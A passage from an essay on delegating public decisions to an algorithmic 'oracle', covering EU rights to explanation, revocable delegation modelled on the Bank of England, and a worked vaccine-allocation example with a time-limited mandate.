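European data protection law gives people some rights of this kind. When a company makes a fully automated decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the result. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation could include how different data would have changed the result.

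Even a very opaque oracle could give that kind of explanation. It could tell an applicant that she would have received the contract if her income had been €200 higher, and she could check whether it had used the correct income. This explanation would probably not fully satisfy Danaher, because it does not show why income should count so much.

Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms. Algorithms can find tax evasion that overworked officials would miss, and he takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that they could protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, although programmers can also build prejudice into them. He considers having a person review the algorithms' decisions but doubts that this is enough, because a reviewer who cannot understand why an algorithm reached a decision is in a poor position to overrule it.

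### Delegation that can end

A government can delegate some decisions to an oracle without giving it a right to rule, as long as the government keeps the power to take them back. Britain already does something similar with interest rates. Since 1997 the elected government has set a target for inflation and been accountable for that choice, while the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate that it thinks will meet the target. The Treasury can take over in an extreme emergency, and Parliament can change the law.

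The town could divide the vaccine decision the same way. Suppose the council wants to prevent as many deaths as possible while reserving 200 doses for the poorest district. If the benefits are proportional to the doses, the other 800 doses will prevent 16 deaths under the care home plan and the reserved ones 2.4, for a total of 18.4. That is about 1.6 fewer than without the guarantee, but the number of deaths prevented in the poorest district doubles from two to four. The oracle can give the council these figures before the vote, and the councillors have to defend their choice to the voters. The oracle would then choose the recipients for three months, and its mandate would end there unless the council renewed it.

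This arrangement also meets much of Darwall's objection. People would have to follow the allocation because their council had adopted it, and they could demand an explanation from the councillors. An oracle cannot resign or stand for re-election, so someone who can has to take responsibility for using it.

A patient has the right to dismiss an excellent surgeon, even if doing so leaves the patient worse off. By the same reasoning, the council could have the right to end the oracle's mandate, even though a defender of step 4 may be correct that dismissing an oracle that is always right can only make the results worse. The comparison is weaker when the decision affects other people. If the council took the decision back and allocated the doses badly, the people who died might not include anyone who had voted for the change. This is a good reason to require a public debate and a waiting period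 before the council can end the mandate early, but not to make the mandate permanent.

The philosopher Loren Lomasky, another contributor to the exchange on Cato Unbound, argued that voters who cannot judge policies can still "throw the rascals out", and that this is good enough. Voters can only do the same to an oracle if they have something to replace it with. A town that has dismissed its health planners and keeps its records in a form that only the oracle can use may have the legal right to end the oracle's mandate but no practical way to do so. To keep that option open, the town would have to keep employing people who can plan a vaccination campaign and occasionally let them run one without the oracle, even though the results would probably be slightly worse.
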